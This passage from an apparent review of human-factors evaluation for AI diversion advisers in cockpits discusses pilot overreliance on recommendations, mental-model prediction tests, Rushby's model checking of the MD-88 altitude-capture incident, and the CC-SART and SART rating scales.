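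The marks let controllers diagnose a fault. Hawk had treated an aircraft called TomJet as relevant because another was catching up with it, but the controllers considered the 12-knot difference in speed negligible and concluded that Hawk was too cautious. On another occasion Hawk departed from normal practice by continuing to give headings to an aircraft that they would have returned to its own navigation. They couldn't work out why, even though Hawk is a simple rule-based agent.

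Controllers valued Falcon's complete plans but found them harder to interpret, and one described the display as "a lot to interpret". Seeing how an agent worked did not necessarily make them trust it. Their confidence fell, reasonably, when the display let them see it repeat a mistake.

The study supports marking the few things that restricted a choice, such as the storm that ruled out a direct route to Brook. It did not measure how many errors pilots would catch. The controllers were observing, and Procter and colleagues do not report how many took part. Bluebird's agents also have more authority than a cockpit adviser. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) places them between EASA's Levels 2 and 3, because they can choose and carry out actions that a human can override. A pilot with a Level 1B adviser has to make the decision, and may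 examine the display more closely or just look for the answer.

### Recommending an airport or supporting the pilot throughout

All these techniques can explain a recommendation, but a system can also help without making one. Studies led by Zelun Tony Zhang at the German research institute fortiss explored this alternative with pilots.

The first study, *Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit* (Zhang, Liu and Hußmann, 2021), concerned cockpit AI in general and used interviews of about an hour and a half each with three test pilots and a former airline pilot. The pilots wanted explanations mainly when advice differed from what they expected. They worried more that the system would fail to cope with a complicated situation and add to their work when they were busiest. Four people can't represent the profession, but their concern is a reason to ask what an advisory system should do before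 asking how it should explain its advice.

In the second study, Zhang and colleagues showed two diversion prototypes to eight pilots, seven of them from airlines. One prototype ranked airports by criteria the pilot had set. The other ran throughout the flight and marked notable facts, such as a storm on the way to an airport, without ranking anything. The interviews showed that pilots start planning a diversion long before they need one, by keeping a plan B and checking that it remains valid. They didn't expect to trust a tool blindly, but they didn't want to have to decide during an emergency how far to trust it.

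The later experiment compared the two approaches directly. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, recruited 32 professional pilots from four German airlines and gave each of them one of four versions of a diversion page:

- A plain table of airports, with no AI.
- Recommendations: after an emergency began, the system ranked the airports and marked up to three. Yellow and red cells showed which criteria an airport barely met or failed.
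- Continuous support: the coloured cells were available from normal flight onwards, with no ranking.
- Both: coloured cells in normal flight, then recommendations in the emergency.

Eight pilots used each version, flying alone in a desktop simulator of an Airbus A320 with the page on a tablet. Each pilot faced, in order, an engine failure after leaving Geneva, a passenger's heart attack over the Atlantic and the sudden closure of Hamburg airport. In each of the first two scenarios, nearly everyone chose the same airport, whichever version they had.

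The Hamburg scenario contained a trap, based on a diversion that one of the interviewed pilots had flown. The system recommended Hanover, which looked good in the table. But many other flights bound for Hamburg would also divert there, and the system did not take traffic into account. Zhang and colleagues counted a pilot as overreliant if they chose Hanover without considering the traffic.

| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Rejected Hanover because of traffic |
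|---|---|---|
| Plain table | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

Only the recommendations version differed significantly from the plain table (p = 0.02). This is good evidence that recommendations can lead experienced pilots to overlook something they would otherwise consider. The evidence that continuous support protects them is much weaker, because the gap between six pilots with recommendations alone and three with both could easily be chance (one-sided Fisher's exact test, p = 0.16).

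The researchers had told every pilot beforehand that the AI did not account for anything missing from the table. Six of the eight pilots who received recommendations still overlooked the traffic. A general warning during training may therefore be too weak. A line beside the ranking, such as "Traffic at Hanover not considered", is worth testing separately.

The coloured cells had a similar but smaller effect. The system marked slightly wet runways in red, including Berlin's. Pilots with the plain table dismissed the wet runway in a few words or didn't mention it. Many who saw the red cell found it hard to ignore, although they too considered the runway safe. A designer who removes the ranking but keeps the colours still steers the pilot, so each colour needs a threshold that pilots accept.

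Recommendations did not save time compared with continuous support. After the engine failure, pilots with any of the three AI versions decided on average 85 to 119 seconds faster than those with the plain table, though the difference for recommendations alone narrowly missed significance at the 5% level. In the medical emergency, pilots with both kinds of support were 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, but this difference was not significant either (p = 0.073). Many of the pilots with both had already chosen Casablanca in case of an emergency, so the recommendation confirmed their plan, while pilots with only the recommendation had to start by checking it.

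That advantage depended on how well the pilots' preparation fit the emergency. Pilots spent several minutes securing the failed engine, and by then the aircraft had moved. When Hamburg closed, they needed an airport convenient for the passengers but had mostly prepared for an urgent landing. Continuous support is therefore a good basis for a diversion page, but a crew can't rely on it to have the right plan ready.

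Several pilots proposed that the system hold back its recommendation until they had chosen an airport themselves. One compared this with a captain who asks for the first officer's opinion before giving their own. Studies in other fields have found that such delays reduce overreliance but annoy users, who get no help while they wait. Continuous support could provide that help. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), a study of expert decisions outside aviation, notes that researchers still lack a model of how tools of this kind influence their users, so it would be premature to assume that combining continuous support with a delayed recommendation works.

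Letting pilots edit the criteria also has mixed effects. One pilot tried to make the system rank his preferred airport first, failed, and reconsidered his choice. Others relaxed the criteria until their favourite came first and took the result as confirmation. A page that lets pilots edit the criteria should keep showing the original ranking beside the edited one.

Of the studies here, this experiment applies best to a diversion adviser, because airline pilots used one to choose where to divert. But the groups were small, 30 of the 32 pilots were first officers, and no pilot had a colleague who might have mentioned the traffic. The recommendations also came from a hand-tuned formula rather than a learned model, though Zhang and colleagues point out that the formula's many criteria made it just as hard to see why an airport ranked first.

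Each pilot saw only one version, so none could compare them. Dubus, Brock and Mackay (2024), in *Integrating Rigorous Qualitative Methods into the Design and Evaluation of Safety-Critical Systems*, recommend instead that each pilot perform equivalent tasks with at least two autopilot display designs, in varied order, and then discuss the strengths and weaknesses of each. A company could use this method to narrow down its options before paying for a larger trial that counts errors.

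Such discussions might also expose problems that have little to do with AI. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, only three pilots asked why the system had recommended an airport, and four asked how it weighted the criteria. Seventeen wanted to know what the figures covered, such as whether "fuel at destination" included the final reserve. A pilot who guessed wrong about that label would overestimate the aircraft's fuel at Arden by 1,200 kg.

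## Comparing the system's behaviour with the pilot's mental model

The pilots who wondered whether "fuel at destination" included the final reserve knew they were unsure, but a pilot who is confident and wrong about a system doesn't ask. A company therefore has to find out what pilots believe its adviser will do, including beliefs they have never had reason to question, and compare those beliefs with what the adviser does.

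Nearly all the evidence on how to compare a system's behaviour with the pilot's mental model comes from conventional automation. Most of it concerns *modes*, the settings that determine how a system behaves. For example, an autopilot may climb at a fixed rate in one mode and hold its altitude in another. A pilot who is wrong about which mode is active, or who misunderstands what it does, is likely to experience an *automation surprise*, where the system does something the pilot did not expect or cannot explain.

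### Ways to find out what pilots believe

An interviewer can ask pilots to explain how a system works. Incidents are a good source of questions. The Flight Safety Foundation (2008) quotes a Boeing 757 captain whose first officer selected an altitude of 6,100 feet and a descent mode called flight level change, which did not protect the altitude restrictions on the approach. An interviewer could describe the same approach to other pilots and ask whether the aircraft would meet the restrictions.

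Interviews show what pilots can recite on the ground, which may differ from the knowledge they use in flight. In a think-aloud session, pilots fly a simulator and say what they notice and why they act. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, advise making such reports part of the crew's usual duties, so that talking doesn't become an extra task. But pilots rarely mention an assumption that seems obvious to them. For example, a pilot who believes the autopilot always levels off at the selected altitude has no reason to say so until the autopilot fails to level off.

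A prediction test reveals such assumptions. The experimenter freezes the simulator, covers the displays and asks the pilot questions such as "Which mode will the autopilot be in at 5,000 feet?" or "What will the aircraft do if you turn this wheel now?" The simulation then resumes and shows whether the pilot was right. Each question has a correct answer, so the experimenter can count errors.

A wrong answer can mean that the pilot has lost track of the current mode, or knows the mode but misunderstands it. To find out which, the experimenter can uncover the displays and ask again. If the pilot now answers correctly, a clearer display might be enough. If not, the pilot's mental model is wrong.

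Freezing a simulator to ask questions is an established way to measure situation awareness. In *Pilot Situation Awareness of Commercial Aircraft Flight Management Systems*, Smith (2000) adapted one such method, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, to cockpit automation, but tested too few pilots to draw conclusions.

The questions can also raise the awareness they are meant to measure. Taylor (2019), in *Development and Initial Evaluation of a Reinforced Cue Detection Model*, found signs of this in a small group of airline pilots questioned during simulated flights. A company that asks pilots about the age of a weather report therefore shouldn't use the same flight to measure whether they would have noticed its age unprompted.

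### What airline pilots knew about their flight management system

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied the flight management system, the set of computers that can fly an airliner along a programmed route. They first surveyed 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline, and 135 replied. About two-thirds of those who replied agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes and features they didn't understand. Pilots who had been surprised may have been more likely to reply.

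In one reported surprise, air traffic control had told a crew to cruise at 29,000 feet, but the crew had left the planned 31,000 in the computer. At the point where the aircraft should have begun its descent, it stayed level and slowed from 280 to 190 knots. Once the pilots started the descent themselves, the computer used an excessive rate of 6,000 feet per minute to regain the planned path.

Sarter and Woods then built a simulated flight around the problems that pilots had reported. Twenty airline pilots each flew for about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen had experience on aircraft with such automation, averaging about 1,000 hours, and six were finishing their 737-300 training. An instructor acted as the other pilot and as air traffic control, while an observer recorded what each pilot did. In quiet phases, the researchers also asked the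 pilots what the automation would do in various circumstances. They didn't freeze the simulator, so pilots could look at the displays as they answered.

Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. The pilots did much worse on questions about unusual events and about what the system would do next.

| What the researchers asked | Result |
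|---|---|
| How to abandon a take-off at 40 knots with the autothrottle on | 16 of 20 left out an essential step, disconnecting the autothrottle |
| Which autothrottle modes the display would show during take-off | 5 of 20 named both of the important ones |
| When the go-around mode becomes available during a landing | 5 of 20 knew the altitude |
| How to leave the approach mode once the aircraft is following the landing beams | 3 of 20 knew all three ways, and 7 knew none |

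Failing to disconnect the autothrottle in the abandoned take-off could be dangerous, because below 64 knots it pushes the levers forward again after the pilot has pulled them back. One of the four pilots who remembered to disconnect it did so only because it seemed to be standard procedure, and didn't know what would happen otherwise. Judged by actions alone, this pilot would have appeared to have an accurate mental model.

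The researchers also switched off the simulated glideslope, the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at the display where the glideslope symbols had been. The display indicated the failure only by removing the symbols, and people easily overlook something that is missing.

Pilots were often unaware of gaps in their knowledge of the system. After the flight, some told the researchers things like "I never knew that I did not know this." Others could recite a fact about the system but not apply it when the situation called for it, which Sarter and Woods call *inert knowledge*. Something similar may have happened to the pilots in Zhang and colleagues' diversion experiment who overlooked the traffic at Hanover despite a general warning beforehand.

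The percentages come from 20 volunteers and an aircraft of the early 1990s, so they are weak evidence of how well today's pilots know today's systems. But the gap between using a system routinely and predicting its behaviour also applies to an AI adviser. A company that watches pilots use its adviser on ordinary diversions will probably conclude that they understand it, even if they can't predict what it will do.

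### Pilots who looked at the wrong mode and left it

A later study by Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens, published in 2007, added eye tracking. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) evidently describes the same experiment. Ten captains and ten first officers who flew the Boeing 747-400 for two American airlines completed a simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles. The researchers introduced problems during the flight, such as a late runway change and false mode labels on the display. Afterwards, they tested each pilot's mental model of the automation.

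In one problem, the researchers put the aircraft into VNAV ALT during the cruise, a mode that would keep it level when it reached the point where it should descend. The pilots needed to change to VNAV PTH. According to Mumaw and Billman, only four of the 20 had the right mode in time. Of the other 16, nine had looked directly at the wrong mode and done nothing about it. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and did not understand why it had stayed level.

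A more conspicuous label might have helped the seven pilots who never looked at it. It would have been less help to the nine who did, unless it also stated what the mode would do. "VNAV ALT: will not descend" is closer to what they needed. The eye-tracking data can't show whether those nine misunderstood the mode or were thinking about something else, so the researchers also asked how each mode behaves.

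Pilots can also miss the consequences of a wrong mode. In a simulator experiment reported in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (Johnson and Pritchett), airline pilots flew approaches in a mode that holds a set descent angle. On one approach, an experimenter secretly switched the aircraft to a mode that holds a set descent rate, and the aircraft began to sink too fast. Ten of the 12 pilots did not detect this before the aircraft was well off its path.

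Mumaw and Billman suggest that the right control action may be the best single evidence of a pilot's awareness, because the pilot has to see, understand and respond to produce it. Actions are weaker evidence when the system gives advice, because a pilot who accepts a correct recommendation may have understood it or may have accepted it without thinking. An assessor can distinguish the two only by having the pilot predict the system's behaviour or by checking whether the pilot rejects wrong advice.

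### Running two state diagrams together

Experiments with pilots are slow, and each covers only a few of the situations that could arise. If engineers can write down what the system does and what a pilot expects, a computer can compare the two in every situation the descriptions allow. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) shows how to make this comparison.

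The method uses *state diagrams*. A state diagram lists the conditions that a system can be in and the events that move it from one to another. Engineers draw one for the automation and a simpler one for the pilot's mental model. They also write a rule for when the two agree, because a pilot can safely ignore many internal details. The comparison then goes as follows:

1. Start both diagrams in states that agree.
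2. Apply the same event to both, such as a button press or the aircraft nearing an altitude.
3. Check whether what the automation will now do is still what the pilot expects.
4. Repeat with every possible event, from every combination of states that can arise, and print the sequence of events that leads to any mismatch.

A program called a model checker does the searching. Engineers routinely use model checkers on computer hardware and communication protocols, where Rushby says that completely exploring a simplified model generally finds more faults than partially testing the real system. This may not be true of cockpits, and Rushby recommends the method in addition to trials with pilots.

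A program cannot read a pilot's mental model, so someone has to supply it. Rushby, Crow and Palmer (1999), in *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions*, prefer a generic model to an individual pilot's, since the aim is to find designs that would mislead many people. They suggest deriving it from training manuals or from simple expectations such as "this button should behave like a toggle".

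Prediction tests are another source for the pilot's mental model, and probably a better one where a wrong belief is common. In Sarter and Woods's experiment, six of the 20 pilots wrongly thought that they could leave the approach mode by pressing its button a second time. An engineer who had put that belief into a state diagram would have found the mismatch with the system's behaviour at once.

### An altitude capture that a pilot cancels by accident

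Rushby demonstrates the method on an incident from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. One crew had clearance to climb from 2,100 to 5,000 feet. The captain set 5,000 feet on the control panel, which armed *altitude capture*, the function that makes the autopilot level off at that altitude. The aircraft climbed at about 2,000 feet per minute.

Shortly after the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, the autopilot switched automatically to a mode called ALT CAP, which flies the smooth curve from the climb into level flight. It also disarmed the capture, since the levelling-off had already begun. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned a wheel to raise the climb rate to about 4,000 feet per minute. This returned the autopilot to an ordinary climb, with no capture armed. As the aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet, the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't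 arm." The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet after the captain intervened.

The capture had in fact armed, but the captain had then unknowingly cancelled it. Someone who interviewed the captain afterwards might have recorded a failure to arm and looked for the fault in the wrong place.

The pilot's diagram has three states: holding an altitude, climbing with a level-off to come, and climbing without one. The autopilot's diagram has a fourth, ALT CAP. The table shows the states in both diagrams as the incident unfolds, starting from an ordinary climb.

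| Event | State in the pilot's model | State of the autopilot | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Climbing, no level-off | Climbing, capture not armed | Yes |
| Pilot arms the capture | Climbing, will level off | Climbing, capture armed | Yes |
| Aircraft nears 5,000 feet | Climbing, will level off | ALT CAP, capture no longer armed | Yes |
| Pilot changes the climb rate | Climbing, will level off | Climbing, capture not armed | No |
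| Aircraft reaches 5,000 feet | Holding 5,000 feet | Still climbing | No |

When the aircraft nears 5,000 feet, the autopilot enters a state that the pilot's model doesn't contain. That causes no trouble by itself, because the aircraft will still level off. The models part at the next step, when the pilot changes the climb rate. Rushby's rule for agreement captures this in one line:

Pilot expects a level-off = (capture is armed) or (mode is ALT CAP)

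Both sides must be true or both must be false. After the pilot changes the climb rate, the left side is true and the right side is false. The model checker found this sequence in 0.24 seconds on a late-1990s computer. It was this fast because Rushby left out the aircraft's actual altitude, speed and climb rate, and kept only the mode and whether the capture was armed.

Rushby did not know whether the diagram matches the real MD-88 autopilot in every detail, so the analysis demonstrates the method but does not certify anything about the aircraft. The problem also arises in another autopilot Rushby describes, where a similar capture mode complicates what happens when a pilot turns the altitude dial during a climb. *Model Checking Interactor Specifications* (2001) uses the MD-88 incident to argue that engineers can catch such problems early by modelling the interface between pilot and automation.

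### Changing the behaviour, the display or the training

A designer who finds a mismatch can change what the system does, what it shows or what pilots learn.

Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer, who had found the same problem by examining a specification by hand, proposed keeping the capture armed until the aircraft reaches the selected altitude, so that a change of climb rate would no longer cancel the level-off. When Rushby ran this repair through the model checker, he found another mismatch. Pressing the altitude-hold button now disarmed the capture, although the pilot would expect it to stay armed for the next climb. Rushby corrected that and found a third mismatch. If the pilot pressed the capture button again during ALT CAP to cancel the level-off, the aircraft would level off anyway. Rushby then made the autopilot ignore the button in that mode, and a search of all seven possible states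 found no more mismatches.

Leveson and Palmer had warned that their repair might disturb other functions, but they did not find the altitude-hold problem when they checked by hand. A designer who fixes the cause of one surprise should therefore rerun the whole comparison.

When the MD-88's autopilot disarmed the altitude capture, a small window on the display went from "ALT" to blank. Pilots overlooked this kind of cue when the glideslope failed. A message such as "Level-off cancelled" would have been harder to miss. At 4,000 feet per minute, the captain had roughly 13 seconds between turning the wheel and reaching 5,000 feet, which was probably enough time to read the message and respond.

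Engineers can also include the display in the formal comparison. Rushby modelled the repaired autopilot with a light that was on exactly when the capture was armed, and modelled a pilot who sometimes misremembered whether it was armed. As long as this pilot checked the light before every action, no action had an unexpected result. Checking that consistently is a demanding requirement, and only trials with pilots can show whether they meet it.

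An instructor could teach pilots that changing the climb rate during ALT CAP cancels the level-off. This would add the missing fourth state to the pilot's model, making the two diagrams agree. But the captain turned the wheel a tenth of a second after the mode changed, too soon for anyone to read the new mode. Pilots would have to learn a habit instead, such as checking the capture after every late change of climb rate. They may also forget the extra state over time. Rushby cites research suggesting that people unconsciously simplify their mental models by dropping the parts they rarely use.

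In this case, changing the system's behaviour is the best remedy, because it protects even a pilot who hasn't read the display or remembered the training. Training is more useful where the behaviour is right but unfamiliar. For example, Rushby suggests comparing an Airbus A320 pilot's mental model with an A340's behaviour to find out what a conversion course should emphasise.

If even the simplest mental model that matches the system's behaviour needs a diagram with many states, the system may be too complicated for people to operate reliably. But a small diagram does not guarantee safety, because the method leaves out attention and memory. As Rushby acknowledges, it cannot show that a pilot will recall the right model under pressure.

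### When one display goes with two behaviours

Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann developed a related method that gives more attention to the display. The analyst sorts the machine's states into groups that the user has to tell apart to do the task. The analyst then runs the machine and the user's model together and looks for points where the user would place the machine in the wrong group. The analyst also looks for actions whose effects are missing from the user's model, and actions that the user wrongly believes are available.

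The analyst also needs to check the display separately, by listing what it shows in each state and looking for two states that look identical but respond differently to the same action. If two such states exist, the pilot cannot tell from the screen what the action will do, and better training on the modes wouldn't supply the missing information. Rushby notes that Degani and Heymann found such a case in an autopilot then in use.

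The MD-88 display passes this test in principle. The mode window shows "VERT SPD" whether or not the aircraft will level off, but the window beside it shows "ALT" in one case and is blank in the other, so a pilot must read both windows to tell the difference. The analyst should therefore apply the test both to the full display and to the parts pilots look at, which eye tracking can establish.

FOCUS, the prototype for startled pilots, could fail the test when nothing on the display is highlighted. The pilot may be looking in all the right places, or FOCUS may be off. The pilot would be right to feel reassured only in the first case, so the display has to make clear whether FOCUS is on.

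### Advisers with no compact state diagram

The MD-88 example needed seven states. A diversion adviser that weighs fuel, weather and runway length at three airports has nine inputs, each of which can take any value in a range. If engineers divided each range into ten bands, they would have a billion combinations. Model checkers can handle very large numbers of states, but the bands would hide where the recommendation changes. In the constructed diversion example, the recommendation changes from Arden to Brook when Arden's crosswind passes 11.25 knots. With ten equal bands up to 30 knots, that change would fall within the band from 9 to 12 knots.

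A neural network has no short formula from which engineers could calculate such a boundary, and its boundaries may lie where nobody would think to look. A pilot's model of an adviser is also more likely to be a rule of thumb, such as "it picks the airport where we'd land with the most fuel", than a neat set of states.

Engineers can still draw a state diagram for the part of the adviser that surrounds the model, however complicated the model itself is. This software either has current weather or doesn't, shows a ranking or withholds it, and is waiting for the crew's choice or has received it. If a crew accepts Arden and new data then put Brook first, the route on the map might stay at Arden or switch to Brook. Engineers can write out the rules for such cases in full and compare them with what pilots expect, as Rushby did for the autopilot.

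For the learned part, they have to replace the exhaustive search with something weaker.

**Sampled scenarios.** Engineers can write the pilot's rule of thumb as a small program, run it and the adviser on thousands of simulated diversions, and collect the cases where they differ. In the constructed example, the rule "most fuel on arrival" always picks Arden. When only Arden's crosswind varies, from 0 to 30 knots, the adviser picks Brook over the upper 62.5% of that range. The rule is therefore a poor guide to the adviser's choice on windy days, and one sentence in a training course could correct the pilots' understanding.

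If engineers test 3,000 random diversions and find no mismatch, they can be 95% confident that the true mismatch rate is below about one in 1,000, but only for diversions like those they sampled. They should therefore add cases close to the points where the recommendation changes, and unusual combinations such as a medical emergency with a closed runway. In *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013) combined simulation with model checking to look for automation surprises. A company could similarly use simulation for the learned ranking and model checking for the software around it.

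In a prediction test, pilots study some diversions with the adviser's recommendations, then predict which airport it will rank first in diversions they haven't studied. Reusing the studied cases would test their memory. The new cases should include enough in which a simple rule gives the wrong answer. For example, if the adviser's first choice is the airport where the aircraft would land with the most fuel in 85 of 100 ordinary diversions, a pilot who thinks that only fuel counts would score about 85% on a random sample and seem to understand the adviser well. The same pilot would score 50% on a test in which another factor puts a different airport first in half the cases.

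The experimenter should also ask how sure the pilot is of each answer. Many of Sarter and Woods's pilots were unaware of the gaps in their knowledge, so the answers to worry about are the confident wrong ones. The pilot can do well without agreeing with the adviser, since someone can correctly predict that it will choose Brook and still prefer Arden.

The same test would suit Hawk, the rule-based air traffic agent in Project Bluebird. Experimenters could freeze the traffic, ask controllers which instruction Hawk would give next, and measure how often they are wrong. Hawk sometimes puzzled controllers even though engineers can read its logic, so readable logic does not guarantee that a system will be predictable to its users.

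**Surrogate models.** A surrogate is a simple model, such as a short decision tree, that engineers fit to the outputs of a complicated one. They can compare every branch of the tree with the pilot's rules, though this comparison is exhaustive only for the surrogate. They can still put an upper limit on how often the pilot's rules differ from the complicated model. For example, if the surrogate picks a different airport from the adviser in 3% of a large set of new cases, and the pilot's rules differ from the surrogate in 2% of the same cases, the pilot's rules can differ from the adviser in at most 5% of them.

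That limit is an average, and the surrogate may well fail in rare diversions where the crew most needs to know what the adviser will do. Engineers should examine each case in the 3%. They should also rerun every mismatch on the adviser itself, because some will come from the surrogate's mistakes.

These comparisons are valid only for the version of the adviser that the engineers tested. During Sarter and Woods's survey, the airline's aircraft were using three slightly different versions of the flight management software, and pilots submitted 54 reports of entries rejected because of these differences. Retraining an adviser can change it in less obvious ways, because the screen looks the same and only the rankings shift. Before releasing a new version, the company can run the old and new versions on the same diversions and brief pilots on the cases where the recommendation has changed.

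## Rating cognitive compatibility with questionnaires

A pilot can correctly predict an adviser's recommendations and still find its display hard work to read, because they have to translate every figure into more familiar terms. Prediction tests don't measure that effort, but a questionnaire can do so in a few minutes and at almost no cost. CC-SART is the questionnaire designed for this purpose. It is a set of rating scales for cognitive compatibility that the British researcher Robert Taylor developed in the 1990s for military cockpits.

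### The idea and its military origin

Engineers have discussed compatibility since at least 1951, when the term meant the match between a signal and the response to it. For example, a warning light on the left should go with a switch on the left. Psychologists later distinguished this physical match from the match between a display and its user's understanding. Taylor concentrated on the second kind, at a time when military pilots were complaining of being "swamped with data and starved of information" and designers expected computers to take over some of the pilot's thinking.

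Taylor, Shadrake and colleagues describe the early work on the scales in a paper in *Situation Awareness* (1996), a volume from the NATO research group AGARD. They use a working definition agreed by an international defence research panel, in which cognitive compatibility means displaying information consistently with the user's knowledge and mental processes, from sensation to reasoning, so that the user can achieve a goal more easily. An online guide, *Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART)*, quotes a simpler version: "ease of perceiving, thinking and doing, in line with past experience, training and expectations".

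Taylor wanted designers as well as researchers to use the measure. *Cognitive approach to human-centered systems design* (Taylor, 1996) linked it to a standard division of human performance into skilled habit, learned rules and reasoning from knowledge, to provide a framework for specifying what users need.

### How Taylor's team found the scales

The researchers based their scales on people's descriptions of what made a display easy or hard to use. Thirty staff members, none of them aircrew, did a simple task in a simulated aircraft. Words, symbols or tones indicated whether another aircraft was to the left or right, and participants pressed a key to turn towards a target or away from a threat. The researchers made some versions awkward, for instance by swapping the left and right keys or showing the participant's own aircraft flying down the screen.

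After three versions, each person had to name a quality important for compatibility that two of the versions shared and the third lacked. This produced 32 qualities, and the team kept 22. Twenty people, most of whom had taken part before, then rated 16 versions on all 22 qualities. Most of the ratings fell into three groups, which became the basis of the questionnaire.

People responded faster in situations they rated as more automatic (a correlation of −0.59 with response time) and more slowly in those they rated as more contradictory (0.58). They made too few errors to analyse, so the study links compatibility with quick responses but does not show whether it leads to correct ones, which is what matters most when an adviser is wrong.

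### The scales of CC-SART

The finished questionnaire has three dimensions and ten elements, each rated from 1 to 7. The explanations of the elements are shortened from the team's development paper.

| Dimension | What it contrasts | Elements |
|---|---|---|
| Level of processing | Automatic processing with analytic, abstract processing | Naturalness (seems normal without learning), automaticity (habit, without conscious thought), association (connects ideas or sensations), intuitiveness (spontaneous insight) |
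| Ease of reasoning | Confusing and contradictory with straightforward and understandable | Straightforwardness, confusability, understandability, contradiction |
| Activation of knowledge | Strange and unusual with recognisable and familiar | Recognisability (belongs to a known class of things), familiarity (past experience of it) |

There are three versions:

- The 13-scale version includes the dimensions and the elements, so it gives the fullest diagnosis.
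- The 10-scale version has only the elements.
- The 3-scale version has only the dimensions. It is less diagnostic, but Taylor considered it the best choice for repeated ratings during continuous activity.

The longer versions fit best at the end of a simulator flight. Taylor's team used an older questionnaire, SART, this way, giving people its three main scales during pauses and the full set afterwards.

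### SART and its formula

In SART, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, people rate their own situation awareness. Taylor built it from qualities that aircrew had named. Its three dimensions are the demand on the person's attention (D), the supply of attention the person has available (S), and the person's understanding of the situation (U). The score is:

Situation awareness = U − (D − S)

The SART formula assumes that understanding contributes most to awareness, and that a shortage of attention reduces awareness because the person can't keep up with changes. SART also has a ten-element version, which divides each dimension into separate ratings. Demand covers how unstable, complex and variable the situation is. Supply covers alertness, concentration, division of attention and spare mental capacity. Understanding covers the quantity and quality of information, and familiarity. The analyst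 averages the ratings within each dimension before applying the formula.

Pilots with very different ratings for understanding and demand can get the same single score. A pilot in a storm who reports good understanding (5), high demand (6) and moderate supply (4) scores 5 − (6 − 4) = 3. A pilot on a quiet flight who understands little (2), with low demand (3) and the same supply (4), also scores 3. Taylor and colleagues acknowledged this weakness. They called the formula highly simplified, and compared the single score to measuring colour vision with one number when colours differ in three dimensions.

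CC-SART supplements SART with more detailed ratings of understanding. If pilots rate their understanding as low on SART, their CC-SART ratings can suggest whether the display shows contradictory information or is just unfamiliar.

### A constructed example: two displays of one recommendation

Suppose a company has two draft displays for the diversion adviser that recommends Arden over Brook. Display A is the airline's usual airport table, sorted by the adviser's ranking. Pilots can see that Brook has the longer runway but not why it ranks second. Display B is a new bar chart showing how much each factor contributes to Arden's lead. The ratings below are invented group averages.

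High ratings for confusability and contradiction are unfavourable, so the analyst has to reverse them by subtracting each from 8. The development paper predates the finished questionnaire and has no scoring formula for it, though the team did correct the signs of such items before grouping them. The averages within each dimension follow the method for ten-element SART.

| Element | Display A | Display B |
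|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 6 | 4 |
| Automaticity | 6 | 3 |
| Association | 5 | 5 |
| Intuitiveness | 6 | 4 |
| Average, level of processing | 5.75 | 4.00 |
| Straightforwardness | 4 | 5 |
| Confusability, reversed | 5 becomes 3 | 2 becomes 6 |
| Understandability | 4 | 6 |
| Contradiction, reversed | 4 stays 4 | 1 becomes 7 |
| Average, ease of reasoning | 3.75 | 6.00 |
| Recognisability | 6 | 6 |
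| Familiarity | 6 | 4 |
| Average, activation of knowledge | 6.00 | 5.00 |
| Average of all ten elements | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The two displays have the same overall average, but their profiles show different problems. Pilots read display A easily but can't follow its ranking, so it needs to show a reason next to Arden. They can follow display B but aren't used to it, which practice might fix.

The total also changes with arbitrary scoring choices and with mistakes. If the analyst averages the three dimensions instead of the ten elements, A leads by 5.17 to 5.00, because familiarity and recognisability then count for more. If the analyst forgets to reverse the two negative items, A leads by 5.2 to 4.0. The company should report the profile and not choose a display by its total.

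Neither display shows that Arden's weather report is out of date or that Brook should come first. The pilots don't know this, so none of the ten ratings would reveal it.

### What self-ratings miss

The psychologist Mica Endsley argued that people who rate their own situation awareness mostly report how confident they feel about it. According to the online guide, experts have the added difficulty of not always knowing which data they use.

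A study by Taylor's own team shows how a company that relied only on ratings could miss a problem with its automation. Twelve staff members, again not aircrew, tracked a target on a screen while managing gauges and fuel tanks with some help from automation. In two of the four scenarios, the automation announced that it would take over a task completely and then handed the task back. Only three people noticed, although the researchers had warned everyone that the automation was imperfect. Trust and situation awareness ratings did not differ significantly between these scenarios and the two in which the automation cooperated. The participants did, however, compensate for the lost help quite well.

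Military pilots' self-ratings have a similar problem. The AGARD volume's review of the conference notes a study for fighter squadrons in which self-ratings of situation awareness did not correlate with ratings by supervisors and peers.

A misleading display can also score well because it looks familiar. For example, the label "fuel at destination" is ambiguous. If a pilot's old system left the final reserve out of that figure and a new adviser includes it, the pilot would rate the column as familiar and natural, then misread it. This display should score badly under the definition of cognitive compatibility because it doesn't help the pilot achieve a goal, but the scales measure only whether it feels like a good fit.

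It is even stranger to reward an adviser for automaticity, which means a lack of conscious thought. A startled pilot needs to respond to FOCUS's highlight that way, but the safety case for a diversion adviser may depend on the pilot stopping to think, so a high automaticity rating could be a warning sign.

### Evidence for and against SART

Most of the published evidence concerns SART, and it is mixed. In one experiment by Taylor's team, 12 people with no air traffic control experience guided three, six or nine simulated aircraft. The three-dimension score correlated at 0.64 with the percentage of aircraft they handled correctly. Ratings from a single question about awareness correlated nearly as strongly, at 0.58. Some of this relationship may reflect the amount of traffic, since people handling more aircraft performed worse and gave lower ratings.

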